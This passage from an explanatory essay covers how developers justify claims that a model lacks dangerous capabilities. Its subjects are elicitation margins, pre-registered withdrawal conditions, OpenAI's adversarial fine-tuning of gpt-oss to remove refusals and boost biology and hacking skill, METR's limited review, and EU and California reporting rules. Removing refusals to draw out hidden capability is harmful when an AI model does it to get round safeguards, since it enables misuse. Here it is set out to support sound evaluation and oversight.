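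A score of zero also doesn't show how far the model fell short, because a model that nearly solved the tasks and one that never came close would both score 0 of 40. Easier tasks can show the difference. Suppose the dangerous tasks take an expert 40 hours and the model can manage tasks of up to about 4 hours, a tenfold margin. In AISI's cyber tests, 20 times as many tokens let one recent model handle tasks about six times as long, so a tenfold margin would be enough even if the test's token budget was 20 times too small. It might not be enough if the scaffold was also poor. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated with its smaller budget, new models will cross a tenfold margin in about 16 months.

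Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, may need a wider margin. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes judging them by the capabilities a well-resourced actor could draw out through fine-tuning. It also proposes lower capability thresholds for them than for models that stay on the developer's computers, because many more people can modify open-weight models and use them without restrictions.

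Developers can also state in advance which results would change their conclusion, so that they can't look at a score first and then decide it is low enough. The developer in the invented report could promise to withdraw its claim if anyone got the model to solve three of the 40 tasks for less than $50,000, which would give outsiders a reason to try. The promise would defeat its purpose if nobody could ever meet the condition or if the developer kept it secret. If the condition is too sensitive to publish, the developer could publish a hash of it before testing, as Anthropic did with its exploits, and show it to an outside body later.

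### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used several of these substitutes in August 2025, when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can train a downloaded model to stop refusing, so testing only the released version would have shown little about the risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the model as an attacker might. They trained it to answer everything, then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

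OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an attacker who has technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of, for example, over $1 million, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. According to the card, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even after the kind of training this attacker could do, the model did not reach the High capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The conclusion applies to a particular kind of attacker, which OpenAI specified more clearly than most developers do.

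Wallace and colleagues published scores, confidence intervals, refusal results and curves showing how much additional attempts helped. They described the training only in general terms and did not release the modified models. They judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the help this description would give attackers.

On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it beat human experts, who scored about 20%. The training was necessary because a developer that tested only the released version could have mistaken the refusals for inability.

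In biology, the negative claim depended mainly on two comparisons. The first was with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. This comparison supports the claim only as far as readers accept the earlier judgement about o3, and Stein-Perlman criticised OpenAI for not explaining that judgement.

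The second comparison was with human experts, and its result could depend on which expert score was used as the threshold. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, every model that OpenAI tested beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat 80%, the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. The models scored below the experts' median of 42% at finding errors in laboratory protocols, which is more convincing evidence that they lack a capability.

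Every model, including o3, scored zero without hints on all five simulated networks in the hacking tests. Wallace and colleagues had no human results, though they expected that a professional could solve all five. These zeros have the same weakness as the 0 of 40 in the invented report, because no model's result had shown that the set-up could produce a success.

Hints could have served as a partial positive control, since success with help shows that the tools and the scoring work. Wallace and colleagues imply that some models did succeed with hints. OpenAI states in the model card that none did. The tests in the two documents used slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain part of the disagreement, but a reader can't settle it.

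The other hacking results are more informative. On professional-level puzzles, the modified model solved some and did slightly worse than o3. The researchers also tried other training methods and ways of choosing among several answers, but none improved the results by more than four percentage points. They estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought a well-resourced attacker working in private might be able to make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

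Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might have missed some capabilities because their training data were limited, their scaffolds were simple, and other researchers had obtained better results with scaffolds that divide work among several agents. Many of the hacking attempts failed because the model managed its time poorly, had trouble with tools or gave up too soon. They interpret these failures as limits of the model's general ability. They may be right, but a better scaffold can sometimes prevent such failures.

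### What METR could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its plans. According to METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), OpenAI showed METR an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI had modified in the same way. The reviewers also had an hour to question the researchers. METR could therefore judge the sensitive parts of the method without publishing them.

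OpenAI set narrow limits on the review. METR's recommendations had to concern elicitation or additional tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed.

METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It considers eight implemented and a ninth, which was urgent, partly addressed. For example, METR had asked for extra checks on the protocol test because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. OpenAI found that an earlier version had overestimated performance, corrected the test and reran all the models. It also added a new test of the same kind with unpublished questions.

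The partly addressed recommendation was to state clearly what would count as High capability. OpenAI listed this as carried out, but METR disagreed because OpenAI had published no clear criteria. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. This omission is serious because every model scored above one expert mark and below another on the laboratory-knowledge test. Readers would not have learned of the disagreement from OpenAI's account alone.

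METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, though METR says the removal did not change its conclusions. These disclosures make METR's account more credible, but a reader still can't know what a fully independent reviewer would have written.

SecureBio's tests come closer to an independent check on the result. The modified gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 across SecureBio's four question sets, and about 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. This fits OpenAI's finding that the model was close to o3, but does not show how far either model was from High.

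The study gives fairly strong support to the claim that an attacker like the one OpenAI described would have got roughly o3's level of skill out of gpt-oss, and probably no more. Support for the claim that this level is below High is weaker, because outsiders never saw the thresholds and the study included no model at High as a positive control. OpenAI could have used its ChatGPT agent, which it had treated as High in biology a month earlier, but this would have been an imperfect control because the company had applied that label as a precaution.

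### Official channels in Europe, California and beyond

A developer can also handle sensitive methods by showing regulators evidence that it doesn't publish. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that, under the code, a company must give the AI Office a safety and security report before it puts a model on the market. The chapter with this requirement applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice*.

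Besides requiring state-of-the-art elicitation, the code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues note that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice. They suggest that what the code calls "best practice" corresponds to black-box access with minimal information, and that its "more innovative" methods correspond to white-box access. A developer doesn't have to use outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The first exemption could let a developer use one weak inability claim to support another.

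A confidential report helps the regulator much more than it helps the public. If the AI Office reads the full methods and allows the release, outsiders may guess that it found the methods adequate. Outsiders would learn more if the office stated what its staff had checked.

California has put more emphasis on publication. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature states its intent to "create more transparency". According to the law firm ZwillGen, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and whether outside evaluators took part. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The exemption therefore covers commercial secrets as well as dangerous information, although only the latter would help an attacker. A developer could also write an honest summary without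 mentioning how many attempts its testers made.

Under the law, a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own published policy, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises about elicitation vague, since precise ones would be easier to enforce.

Both systems may also reveal mistaken inability claims after release. In California, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Officials must consider trade secrets and security before they share such a report with other parts of government. In the EU, the deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for serious, irreversible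 disruption of critical infrastructure, according to BCLP. These reports arrive too late to support a release decision, but they could show that an earlier test missed something.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. The document advises evaluators to record every change to their elicitation, including settings they tried and discarded, and to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs. It also recommends comparing early results with published scores for the same model as a simple check for a broken set-up. Unlike the Californian and European documents, it is written for outside evaluators. It covers existing automated tests but not how to interpret their results, so it doesn't explain how to argue that a model lacks a capability.

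The network advises testers to adjust their prompts on 70 to 80% of the tasks and report only the score on the rest, so that they don't overstate a model's skill by tailoring prompts to the final test. This rule needs care with negative findings. If the developer in the invented report kept 10 of its 40 tasks for the final test and scored zero, it could claim with 95% confidence only that the model would solve fewer than about 26% of similar tasks, compared with 7.2% for all 40. But a zero on the 30 practice tasks is also strong evidence, because the model failed them even with prompts tailored to them, so the developer should report both scores.

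### What would move a sceptical reader

Suppose the developer in the invented report has now published its token limits and made enough attempts to rule out bad luck, but still withholds its prompts, scaffold and training data. A sceptical reader still thinks there is a 30% chance that the set-up was broken, so her estimate of the chance that the model has the capability remains 23%.

Whether a further addition should move her depends on how much easier it would be to produce with a working set-up than with a broken one. If the probabilities are a and b respectively, the chance that the set-up was broken becomes

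0.3b ÷ (0.3b + 0.7a)

The values of a and b in this table are invented.

| What the developer adds | Probability if the set-up works (a) | Probability if it is broken (b) | Chance that it was broken | Chance that the model has the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that elicitation was "extensive" | 100% | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| An outside body's confirmation that it saw the methods | 95% | 80% | 27% | 21% |
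| An outside body's judgement, after reading transcripts, that the testers matched the two programmers | 80% | 20% | 10% | 9% |
| A success with the same set-up by a model known to have the capability | 95% | 10% | 4% | 4% |

The first addition doesn't change her estimate, because any developer could make it. The positive control changes it most, because a badly broken set-up would rarely pass one. A second team that also scored zero would lower her estimate to about 8% if its set-up was as likely to be broken as the first, and independently so. If there were an even chance that it shared any flaw in the first, her estimate would fall only to about 16%.

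If the developer had both the outside judgement and the positive control, and the two were independent, the chance of a broken set-up would fall to 1.1%. That would still be too high for a regulator who needs it below 1%. A safety margin might persuade the regulator, because the developer would then be claiming that the model fails tasks easier than the dangerous ones.

The developer could put all of this into a short addition to its report:

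> We ran the same prompts, scaffold and limits on our larger model, which had solved 14 of the 40 tasks in an earlier test by a different team. This time it solved 13. The new model also failed 20 easier tasks that take an expert about a tenth as long. A government institute read our full methods and 150 transcripts that it chose, and ran its own tests for four weeks on a version that does not refuse. Its statement, which we could not edit, appears below. Before testing began, we told the institute that we would withdraw this claim if anyone solved three of the 40 tasks while spending less than $50,000. We have withheld our training data and our methods for getting round refusals.

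This text contains nothing an attacker could use, and it would make the reader much more confident in the negative claim even though she hasn't seen any of the prompts. If she doubts the developer's honesty as well as its skill, she should give less weight to the positive control, because the developer ran it and reported the result. The institute's statement would then matter more to her, especially if the institute had watched the larger model solve the tasks.
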